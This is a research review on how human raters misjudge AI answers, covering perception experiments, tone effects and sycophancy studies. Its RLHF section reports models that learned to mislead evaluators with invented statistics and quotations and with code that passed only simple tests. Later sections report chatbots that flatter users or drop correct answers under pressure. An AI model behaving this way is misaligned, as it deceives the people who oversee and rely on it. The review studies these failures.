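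The same reasoning applies to a report that thinking about one's own unethical actions makes a room look darker. In the original experiment, participants rated the room's brightness by choosing a number. Suppose the room has a brightness of 100, and guilty thoughts make everything look 10% darker. The room then looks like 90, so the participant picks a lower number than someone without guilty thoughts.

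Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with grey patches. If guilt makes everything look darker, it should darken the patches as much as the room. A room and a patch that both have a brightness of 100 would both look like 90, so a guilty participant should choose the same patch as anybody else. Participants still chose darker patches after thinking about unethical actions, even though a real change in vision would have cancelled itself out.

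Firestone and Scholl used the test again on a report that people who hold a wide rod across their body see a doorway as narrower, because it has become harder to walk through. In the original experiment, participants judged the doorway's width by telling the experimenter how far to extend a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl instead had them match it by adjusting a second doorway made of two poles. The rod should have made both doorways look narrower, leaving the match unchanged, but people still set the second one too narrow. The effect disappeared when other participants were told that the rod was there to help them balance, like a tightrope walker's pole. Participants who were given no explanation had apparently guessed what the rod was supposed to do.

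The El Greco test proves slightly less than Firestone and Scholl conclude from it. It shows that something other than perception shifted the answers, because a shift in perception would have cancelled out. But people could also have seen a real darkening, and the test would have missed it because it would have cancelled out too. To find it, researchers would have to check whether the effect is larger with numbers than with patches. The conclusion is more secure for the doorway, because the effect disappeared when participants were given a cover story.

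The test also works only if the distortion affects the scale as much as the thing being measured. It doesn't apply to the donkey and seal, where the wish favours one interpretation of a single picture. It does suggest that some biases affect scores for single answers but not comparisons between two. If a rater's bad mood makes every answer seem worse by the same amount, it will lower individual scores but cancel out when the rater compares two answers. The effect of a confident tone in only one of the answers will not cancel out.

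### Whether attention is part of perception

The journal printed 34 commentaries alongside *Cognition does not affect perception*, many of them critical. Some defend particular findings. One describes improved methods for reducing the influence of participants' guesses, and another presents an effect of action on perception that, according to its title, avoids all the pitfalls. Others attack the definitions, with titles that call the idea of pure perception a myth, deny that the line between perception and judgement is clear, or accuse Firestone and Scholl of an "it's just X" fallacy, in which a critic dismisses an effect by renaming it.

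The most important disagreement here is about attention. People can attend to one part of a scene without moving their eyes, and Firestone and Scholl accept that this changes how things look. Attended objects can appear clearer, more detailed and even larger. But they treat most shifts of attention as changes in what reaches the visual system, like moving the eyes or flicking a light switch, because the effect of attention doesn't depend on why the person attended. If someone focuses on one corner of an ambiguous cube, that corner tends to look nearer, whether they focused on it deliberately or because something flashed there.

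A critic can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because attention, unlike a light switch, operates inside the mind and may act on an image the visual system has already begun to process. If someone wants to see a face, attends to the features that suggest one, and then sees one, the wish has changed what they see by directing their attention. Calling this a change of input makes it easier to defend the claim that cognition does not affect perception, but it also makes that claim less surprising. One commentary argues that attention, together with the influence of the senses on each other, shows that vision is not completely sealed off from the rest of the mind. Another argues that thought can influence the later stages of vision through attention but can't affect the early ones.

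Firestone and Scholl concede that attention can sometimes help determine which interpretation of a picture a person sees, and they limit their argument to simpler shifts of focus. The remaining dispute is partly about words, but it has practical consequences. If attention explains motivated perception, then directing people's attention to the same place should remove the bias. If wishes act on processing in some other way, the bias will remain.

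### Recording where people look

In four experiments on students in Münster, Wolf and colleagues used eye movements to test whether motivation changes what people see. They conclude that it changes "where we look, and what we say", but not how the brain interprets what it receives. The experiments support the first half of that conclusion better than the second.

In Experiment 1, 60 people had to say whether a digit was hidden in a patch of visual noise. Two patches appeared for about a third of a second, one above the other, and participants could look wherever they liked. For each digit they reported correctly, participants earned points equal to its value. One patch mostly contained digits above 5 and the other mostly digits below 5, and participants knew which was which.

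Sensitivity (d′) was 0.63 for the high-value patch and 0.45 for the low-value one, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.050). People's eyes also landed slightly closer to the high-value patch, by 0.3 degrees on average. Those who looked closer to it were better at detecting digits there and worse at detecting them in the other patch. Wolf and colleagues found no sign of a remaining difference after adjusting for where each person looked. In a separate test of attention, in which people kept their eyes still, neither location had an advantage. Gaze therefore accounts for the difference, which was small and uncertain.

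Experiment 2 used eye movements to measure perception. Twenty people watched two dots move one after the other and said which had moved faster. When people follow a moving object, the speed of their eyes closely matches how fast the object seems to move. Without rewards, eye speed and spoken judgements were almost perfectly correlated (0.95). Wolf and colleagues then offered half the participants 10 cents for correctly saying that the first dot was faster and 1 cent for correctly choosing the second. They reversed the amounts for the other half.

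The reward shifted people's reports by 1.75 on average, on a scale based on the speed of the dots, but shifted their eye movements by only 0.04. If the higher-reward dot had looked faster, people's eyes should have followed it faster too. This is good evidence that most of the shift in reports was a response bias.

Experiment 2 doesn't rule out a smaller change in perception. With only 20 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.04 runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, so the bias in the eyes could have been half as large as the bias in the reports. The payments also gave people a good reason to favor one answer. If a participant could not tell which dot was faster, guessing the better-paid answer was worth 5 cents on average and guessing the other was worth half a cent. Leong's participants had no such reason because both answers paid the same. Experiment 2 shows that people lean towards a better-paid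 answer without seeing differently, but it doesn't show what happens when both answers pay the same.

Experiments 3 and 4 returned to ambiguous pictures, including the donkey-seal drawing, the B-13 figure and blends of faces and houses. In Experiment 3, 16 people looked freely at each picture and pressed a button whenever its appearance switched. For most pictures, their gaze had begun to move about 300 milliseconds before the press. In the face-house blends, for instance, people looked towards the eyes of the face shortly before reporting that the face had become stronger. They also looked at different places depending on which interpretation they were asked to see, although nobody had mentioned eye movements. The timing does not establish that their gaze moved before the picture's appearance switched, because people need a few hundred milliseconds to press a button, and their gaze could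 have moved during that delay.

Experiment 4 avoided this problem by having 24 people look at a particular spot and making the picture disappear if their eyes wandered. Where they looked changed what they reported. In the blends, when people looked between the face's eyes, the face needed to make up 43% of the picture to seem as strong as the house, compared with 49% when they looked at a feature of the house. The effect was clear for the B-13 figure and the drawing of a young and an old woman, and weaker for the duck-rabbit. It wasn't significant for the donkey and seal, the drawing that Balcetis and Dunning had used (p = 0.107).

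These experiments show that gaze can produce the kind of bias that others have attributed to wishes, but they don't show that it did so in the earlier studies. In Experiments 3 and 4, neither interpretation was tied to a reward. No experiment gave people a reason to want one interpretation while keeping their gaze fixed, which would be the most direct test of motivated perception. Wolf and colleagues preregistered only Experiment 1, and the other three had between 16 and 24 participants each.

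### What gaze does to the brain evidence

Eye movements also make Leong's scans harder to interpret. If people who wanted to see a face spent more of the four seconds looking at its eyes, their visual cortex would have received more information about the face. Activity typical of faces would then increase without any change in how the brain processed the picture.

Eye movements themselves may also affect activity in brain regions that respond to what people see. Wang, Baumgartner and colleagues (2019), in *Individual face- and house-related eye movement patterns distinctively activate FFA and PPA*, recorded how people's eyes moved over pictures of faces and houses. They then had people in a scanner follow a dot along those same paths on a blank screen. A program could tell face paths from house paths about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using activity in two regions: the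 FFA, which normally responds strongly to faces, and the PPA, which normally responds strongly to places.

Houses draw wider eye movements than faces, so width alone might have distinguished the two kinds of path. When the researchers made the paths equally wide, accuracy fell to about 53% but stayed above chance. In a further experiment, the program reached about 56% accuracy in the face region when people followed paths recorded from their own eyes, but failed when the paths came from somebody else.

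A difference in activity in these regions therefore does not prove that people saw the picture differently. But the signal from eye movements is weak, and face paths do not simply activate the face region. In the first of these experiments, house paths produced more activity overall. Leong's program was also trained to recognise faces and scenes, not eye movements, so it may not have responded to gaze in the same way. Wolf and colleagues raise the general possibility that gaze and response behaviour explain the imaging results. To settle the question, somebody would need to repeat Leong's experiment while keeping people's eyes still.

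### Stopping when the news is good

People can also sample selectively by deciding when to stop. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) had 84 people watch televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt. Television factories made mostly televisions, and telephone factories made mostly telephones. Participants could watch for as long as they liked before judging which kind of factory they were in, and they earned points for being right. They had also "invested" in one kind of factory, so they gained extra points for being in that kind and lost points for being in the other, whatever they answered.

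Participants decided that they were in the factory they wanted more often than they really were. They mistook 31% of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones, but only 25% of the welcome factories for unwelcome ones. They also reached the welcome conclusion after watching fewer items, and required weaker evidence from those items, than for the unwelcome one. A second experiment with 92 people gave the same results.

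The diffusion model again fitted best when wishes could affect both the starting point and the drift rate. Gesiarz and colleagues suggest that people gave more weight to the items they were glad to see. The drift bias can hardly mean that people misperceived the items, since a telephone on a conveyor belt doesn't look like a television. This is another reason not to treat a drift bias, including the one in Leong's data, as a sign of altered vision.

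The experiment is closer to rating text than the ambiguous pictures are, because people see the evidence piece by piece and choose when to stop. A rater who already likes an answer might stop checking it earlier than one who doesn't, and miss an error near the end. This may not hold when raters compare answers, though, because the raters de Langis and colleagues recorded skipped more of the answer they later rejected.

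### From pictures to prose

Both sides of the dispute accept that people's goals affect what they look at. Theorists find this uninteresting because it leaves the independence of vision intact. But it may matter most to anyone collecting labels, since an error that no rater looked at will be missing from the labels whichever side is right. Raters can also choose what to look at much more freely than the participants in these experiments. They spend about a minute on an item, compared with a third of a second in Experiments 1 and 4 by Wolf and colleagues and four seconds in Leong's.

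Researchers disagree about whether wishes change how people process what they have looked at. Almost all the experiments on this use faint, noisy or ambiguous pictures, because a wish is most likely to make a difference when the evidence is balanced. The date in the Suez answer is printed clearly, so these experiments give little reason to think that a rater who looks straight at "1859" will see "1869" because he wants the answer to be right.

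A rater who sees every word correctly might still misunderstand the sentence, and the dispute over whether wishes and expectations affect vision is less helpful here than it seems. Firestone and Scholl argue that vision is independent of them, but they treat understanding a sentence as a different mental process from seeing a colour. They could be right about vision, and a rater's hopes could still affect whether he takes a vague claim as true or a blunt remark as rude. Researchers have to test people on text to find out whether that happens.

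## How an answer's style changes the errors raters notice

Hosking and colleagues ran an early test of whether raters misread AI-written text. They suspected that raters would more readily accept a claim stated confidently, and that long words and technical terms would make the writer seem knowledgeable. Linguists had found similar effects in speech, where an accent can change how credible a speaker seems.

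### The experiment with hidden instructions

The researchers varied the style by adding a hidden instruction, called a preamble, to the prompt. The assertive preamble told the model to answer as if it were very knowledgeable, and the cautious preamble told it to answer as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. The simple preamble asked for short words, as if for a child, and the complex preamble asked for long words and technical terms. A baseline set of prompts had no style preamble. Five models from 2023 produced 1,500 answers by summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions.

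Three separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers without seeing the preambles. The first group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The second marked which of seven kinds of error each answer contained. The third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. These last ratings confirmed that the preambles had worked, although simple answers also tended to seem less assertive.

A preamble might also change how many errors an answer really contained, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error to create reference labels. The table shows the percentage of answers in which crowdworkers and researchers found an error. "Inconsistency" means misstating something in the prompt, such as a detail of the article being summarised.

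| Style requested | Factual error: crowd / researchers | Inconsistency: crowd / researchers | Repetition: crowd / researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 / 20.3 | 5.0 / 15.2 | 3.2 / 5.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1 / 12.5 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 2.3 / 4.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 / 24.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 1.2 / 10.5 |
| Simple | 5.1 / 25.0 | 4.1 / 16.7 | 0.3 / 1.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 / 18.6 | 2.4 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 15.2 |

These figures exclude answers in which the model refused, because the cautious preamble raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Including refusals hardly changes the conclusions.

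Crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did in every style, and they got the order of assertive and cautious answers wrong. The researchers found errors in about twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, whereas the crowdworkers found errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones.

The crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the faulty assertive answers, 21% of the faulty baseline answers and 57% of the faulty cautious ones. These figures assume that every answer they flagged was wrong. The real rates were probably lower, because crowdworkers also flag things that are not errors. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, a 2025 comparison of human and AI error marking, reviewers judged only 45.3% of 108 sampled human annotations to be correct, even though the crowdworkers who made them had passed a qualification task.

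These rates describe groups of raters, not individuals. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues combined four labels per answer by majority and counted a tie as half an error. They describe the set-up for this experiment as similar. If the raters worked independently and never reported an error that wasn't there, a group rate of 9% would correspond to about 18% for each rater, and a group rate of 21% would correspond to about 30%.

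The researchers' own figures are based on few answers. Their percentages match 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. We can be fairly confident that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the assertive answers, but much less confident that those answers contained more errors than the cautious ones.

Complexity did not have the effect the researchers expected. Crowdworkers reported factual errors about equally often in simple and complex answers, but the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones, so if anything, the crowdworkers missed more errors in the simple answers.

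### Whether raters overlooked the errors or believed them

Crowdworkers flagged fewer assertive answers, even though the researchers found at least as many errors in them as in other answers, so real differences in accuracy can't explain the gap. General carelessness would explain why crowdworkers missed so many errors in every style, but not why tone made a difference.

Limited checking could explain both. Raters were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read both answers, answer seven questions about each, and look up any doubtful claims. Raters must have left most claims unchecked, and they would naturally have looked up the ones that sounded doubtful. An error stated confidently might therefore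 be less likely to be looked up.

Tone could also have changed what raters believed after reading a claim carefully, as it may have with the Suez Canal date. Or raters might have felt equally doubtful about both kinds of answer but reported the doubt only when the answer sounded unsure. The published totals are consistent with all these explanations, and they don't show how often raters flagged answers without errors in each style.

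Raters reported inconsistencies in only 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. Ignorance of the subject is a poor explanation for this gap, because raters could find these errors by comparing the answer with the prompt on the same screen.

Repetition is the best evidence that some raters failed to notice errors. Raters can spot it without outside knowledge, and there is no obvious reason why trusting the writer would hide it. For baseline, cautious and simple answers, the crowdworkers' repetition rates were within two percentage points of the researchers'. But crowdworkers found repetition in only 1.2% of assertive answers, compared with 10.5% for the researchers, and in 3.2% of complex answers, compared with 15.2%. The researchers' percentages correspond to only six assertive and nine complex answers marked as repetitive, however, and the researchers may have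 counted a reworded point as repetition when a crowdworker would not.

Wording may also affect where people look. In an example from de Langis and colleagues, a rater focused on an odd claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose the answer containing it. One example can't show how often this happens, or whether a strange phrase draws attention away from errors elsewhere.

The preambles also changed the answers' content, not just their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. Assertive answers may have contained errors that were harder to spot, such as precise but invented figures. The researchers checked the answers carefully, but they knew what they expected to find, and an answer's tone would have hinted at its preamble. A cleaner experiment would put the same false date in the same paragraph and change only the words that express confidence.

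### How an overall impression affects separate ratings

Hosking and colleagues had already seen signs that raters struggle to judge one property at a time. In their first experiment, which covered 900 answers, they sometimes paired a normal answer with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower overall more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention.

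Mismatched answers deserve poor ratings for relevance, but they are no more likely than other answers to be false or to contradict themselves. Raters still marked them as worse for factual accuracy and self-contradiction, though not for repetition, refusal or formatting.

The researchers suspect that raters quickly form an impression of the whole answer, and that a bad impression makes them expect particular errors. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. Factual accuracy takes work to check, so the impression can influence its rating more than it can influence whether raters notice a refusal, which is obvious on reading.

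A simpler explanation for part of the result could be that some raters forgot the instruction to judge facts regardless of the prompt. If the prompt asked for a description of a kettle and the answer described a camera's lens, a rater might have called the description false because kettles don't have lenses. This doesn't as easily explain why the mismatched answers seemed to contradict themselves. Even if there was a halo effect, it may have changed how raters understood the answers, or it may only have made them more willing to mark errors in answers they had already rejected.

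Work on summaries suggests that a good impression also hides a single error. Benchmarks usually define a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply this rule when they give a whole summary one label. The researchers had five language models score each sentence separately, then combined the scores either by taking the lowest, so that one bad sentence fails the whole summary, or by taking the average. For a summary with one bad sentence in three, the lowest is 0 and the average is 0.67.

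For all five models, human labels on two benchmarks correlated better with the average judgement than with the lowest. On the other two benchmarks, this was true for three of the models. The models' own mistakes could distort this comparison, so Zhang and colleagues also had a person check a sample of summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence as unsupported by the source. The reviewer confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful.

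Such summaries made up between 2% and 40% of those labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. Some of the confirmed errors were stray menu text from web pages, which raters may have noticed and sensibly ignored. We can't tell from the labels whether raters missed the other errors or decided that one bad sentence didn't matter. Zhang and colleagues did not vary tone, so their results concern the effect of an otherwise accurate summary, not of a confident one.

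People can also prefer one set of answers overall without rating its parts higher. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed with human and AI annotations to a similar degree when judging them sentence by sentence, but 43.9% preferred the AI's set overall and 23.4% preferred the human's. The paper suggests that the AI's annotations seemed more coherent or better formatted. That is a plausible guess, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

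Raters give errors more weight in their overall scores when they are asked to check for errors first. Hosking and colleagues found that almost every type of error correlated more strongly with overall scores when raters had just checked for errors. Among raters who had not, refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much less weight.

### Answers trained to win approval

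More assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. At a given quality score, Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, was more assertive than the other models in the experiment. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, since the models also differed in other ways.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after RLHF. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

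The question-answering model had two versions, each trained with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one on preferences collected on Arena. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

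Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
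|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call an approved wrong output a false positive, though in a test of error detection it would be called a miss. The approval figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fairer. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

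Most of the change looks like evaluators got worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Training barely changed how often the models were right, and approval with the task-specific reward rose by only 6.0 percentage points. If the share of right outputs stayed the same, these totals imply that evaluators approved about 11 more wrong outputs and 5 fewer right ones in every hundred. With the general reward, they approved about 8 more wrong outputs and 1 more right one, and in programming, about 14 more wrong outputs and no more right ones. A general shift towards saying "correct" would have raised approval of the right outputs too.

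Reduced effort does not explain it either, at least in programming. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In question answering, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and most people would need more than ten minutes to read one, so evaluators had to judge the argument without reading all the evidence.

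The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and quotations. One evaluator read and believed such false evidence, agreeing with the answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. This was a failure of sampling, because the evaluator never looked at a case where the program failed. As in the previous example, tone alone does not explain the missed error.

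Wen and colleagues also trained models with a better reward, given only for choosing the correct answer or passing every test. On 160 of the original 250 questions, approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. In question answering, the models' arguments were often unconvincing, which led evaluators to choose "unsure". Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not approving, so evaluators could have approved fewer wrong answers without noticing any more errors.

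Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training produced these results. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to about 480 tokens before giving them to the question-answering model, and never gave the passages to the reward models. By their estimate, this truncation removed the information needed to answer in 86–88% of cases. A model without that information can't work out the right answer, and it earns its reward by sounding convincing.

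Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, this time supplying the full passages, using the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original set-up had produced no improvement. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the task-specific or programming experiments, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problem descriptions.

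This is a serious objection to the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and the original effect sizes are probably not typical. But Chandna and colleagues objected to how the persuasive outputs were produced, and they did not repeat the human study. Evaluators who saw those outputs still approved most of the wrong answers, even with three minutes to judge and money at stake.

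### Hedging, length and formatting

Newer studies test separate parts of the problem. They do not repeat the experiment by Hosking and colleagues with current models, expert raters and more time for checking, so we don't know how much of the original effect would remain.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to isolating tone. People decided whether to accept messages from an AI partner. When the experimenters added hedges to every wrong message, the acceptance rate for those messages fell from 59% to 34%. The rate for correct messages, which had no hedges, went from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant change.

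In signal detection terms, d′ rose from 0.58 to 1.06. But the hedges indicated which messages were wrong, so people could have relied on them without becoming any better at finding errors. There were also only 36 wrong messages.

In another condition, hedges were placed according to the AI's estimated uncertainty, and some appeared in correct messages. People rated those messages as less likely to be correct. The hedges can't have helped them notice errors in correct messages, so the drop most likely came from reduced trust. Reduced trust could also explain part of the crowd's extra suspicion of cautious answers in the experiment with preambles.

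Raters who rely on tone are using a weak guide to accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the degree of hedging scored only 0.56 at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch. How assertive a model's explanations sounded to people correlated only weakly with the model's internal certainty. Raters can often recognise a confident answer, but they can learn little from its tone about whether the model had good grounds for it.

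Length raises a different problem, because a longer answer may really be better. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate length from quality in legal work. It took pairs of better and worse outputs that raters had already compared, regenerated the worse output to reverse which was longer, and collected 300 new comparisons.

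They estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the better output's original advantage over a 50–50 split. The estimate assumes that being longer helped the better output as much as being shorter hurt it, and that nothing else relevant changed. It implies that raters chose the worse output more than half the time once it was the longer one.

These comparisons are strong evidence that length affects preferences, but only if regenerating the worse output did not also improve it. A longer legal answer may cover an exception that the shorter one left out. The comparisons also record only which output people preferred, not which errors they noticed.

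In their guidelines for HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues told raters to choose the clearer or better-formatted answer when both are correct. They also told raters to call one answer "much better" if the other contains a major mistake or if the two differ greatly in readability and formatting. A strong preference for well-formatted answers in this dataset may therefore mean only that raters followed their instructions.

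## How raters' opinions and working conditions change their readings

Every rater sees an answer's tone, length and formatting, but raters can also label the same answer differently because of something outside it. One rater may already agree with the opinion it defends. Another may have seen an AI system's judgment of it first, or may have just read fifty much worse answers.

### Agreement with the rater

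People tend to rate sycophantic models highly. This may be an effect on judgement, where raters understand an answer correctly but score it higher because agreement is pleasant. It may also be an error of reading, where agreement makes the answer seem more accurate or balanced than it is.

The most direct evidence of misreading comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* (Tech Policy Press), participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, one prompted to validate their beliefs, or one prompted to challenge them. Participants viewed the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging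 ones as highly biased, although *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes these two kinds of chatbot as equally biased in opposite directions.

Whether a chatbot presents both sides is a fact about the conversation, so someone who calls one-sided support unbiased seems to have misread it. Their opinion can cause this misreading even without the pleasure of being agreed with. A person who thinks the evidence favours gun control will take a list of that evidence for a fair summary. They will also notice a missing argument less easily than one that contradicts them.

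The chatbots' manner could also explain part of the gap. One had instructions to validate and the other to challenge, and a combative chatbot may sound biased whatever facts it presents. Some people may also have used "biased" to express annoyance, which would be a response bias. A cleaner test would show the same written conversation to people on both sides of the issue.

Rathje and colleagues found that people's enjoyment of sycophantic chatbots depended on validation, while the chatbots' effect on their attitudes depended on a one-sided choice of facts. The work was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported on it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

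Results are less clear for personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, participants had an eight-turn conversation with an approving or disapproving AI about a real conflict of their own.

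Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. This difference in style had no significant effect on rated quality, so warmth is unlikely to explain why people preferred the approving replies.

Participants also trusted the approving AI more, but the trust ratings don't cleanly separate accuracy from pleasantness. The moral trust scale averages "truthful" with items such as "considerate" and "has goodwill". The performance trust scale is closer to perceived accuracy, since it covers whether the AI is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Ratings on that scale rose by 6% in the first experiment and 8% in the live conversations. But a person who feels well treated may rate the AI as "capable" without having judged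 its accuracy.

In an appendix to the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted how often participants described the AI as objective, unbiased or neutral in their own words. Participants did so in 7% of reflections on the approving AI and 8% of those on the disapproving one, which is not a significant difference. In the later article, the researchers stress that participants frequently called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", but by this count participants described the disapproving AI in such terms about as often.

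The count doesn't refute Rathje's result, because it includes only people who brought up objectivity unprompted. The more than 90% of participants who didn't mention objectivity may still have had views on it, and Cheng and colleagues call the count a limited exploratory analysis. People may also expect a chatbot to be neutral about gun control but give an opinion about a quarrel.

In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked participants how objective the adviser seemed, but the article reports the answers only in relation to other effects. An approving reply had a larger effect on how right participants felt when they saw the adviser as more objective. Apparent objectivity could make flattery more persuasive, but it could equally be that people who found the reply convincing then called its source objective.

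All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show whether people reward agreement or penalise criticism. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often interpreted "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This looks like a difference in how people read the replies, although a reply that offers practical suggestions without questioning what the user did arguably does approve of it. Trained student annotators had similar trouble. Two of them agreed on only 49% of answers when sorting them into disapproving, openly approving, implicitly approving and neutral, but on 84% when using just the first two categories. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include a neutral AI, which presents several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing, but the paper is mainly about how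 people feel about human company afterwards.

People may not notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them when the subject is technical, and raters who don't notice it can't allow for it in their ratings. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. When interviewed, most could not tell the difference. Five noticed slight discrepancies but attributed them to things like tone, formatting or depth of explanation, and many others who noticed something thought their own prompts had caused it. Participants rated both chatbots as highly helpful, reliable and enjoyable, though the sample is too small to prove that sycophancy had no effect on the ratings.

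### What warnings and a blunter assistant change

If people overrate agreeable answers because they fail to recognise sycophancy, telling them about it should help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an approving chatbot. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first banner said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third also said that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

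The banner about AI alone had no detectable effect. Each of the two stronger warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations. Assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen warned participant would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen unwarned one only about 53% of the time. Trust fell by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

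This is some evidence that seeming objective and being pleasant are separate impressions, since the warnings detectably affected only one of them. However, the banner also told people what the researchers thought was wrong with the chatbot, so some may have lowered their ratings because that seemed expected, without reading the conversation any differently. Every group also talked to an approving chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether its agreement had made it seem more objective.

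The warnings did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that the smallest effect worth detecting was 0.15 standard deviations. The 95% confidence intervals for the two stronger warnings include reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 in how strongly people felt they were in the right, so a small but useful effect remains possible.

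Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They gave the baseline no special instructions and told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. They told two sycophantic versions to agree with the user, one more strongly than the other. In a test where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. On ordinary questions without this pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54%.

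The researchers then had 200 people talk with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. After statistical adjustment, people rated the objective version lower than the baseline on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions on respect and satisfaction.

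These ratings don't show that people mistook the less accurate versions for more accurate ones, because accuracy was tested in a separate task and the policy questions participants discussed had no correct answers. Respect and satisfaction measure how pleasant the exchange was. Trust is closer to perceived accuracy, but it could have fallen because participants found the replies less polite. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so they can't tell which change people disliked.

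The baseline did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version on respect, satisfaction or trust, even though the strongly sycophantic one gave up correct answers far more readily. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, so people may have had as much agreement as they wanted.

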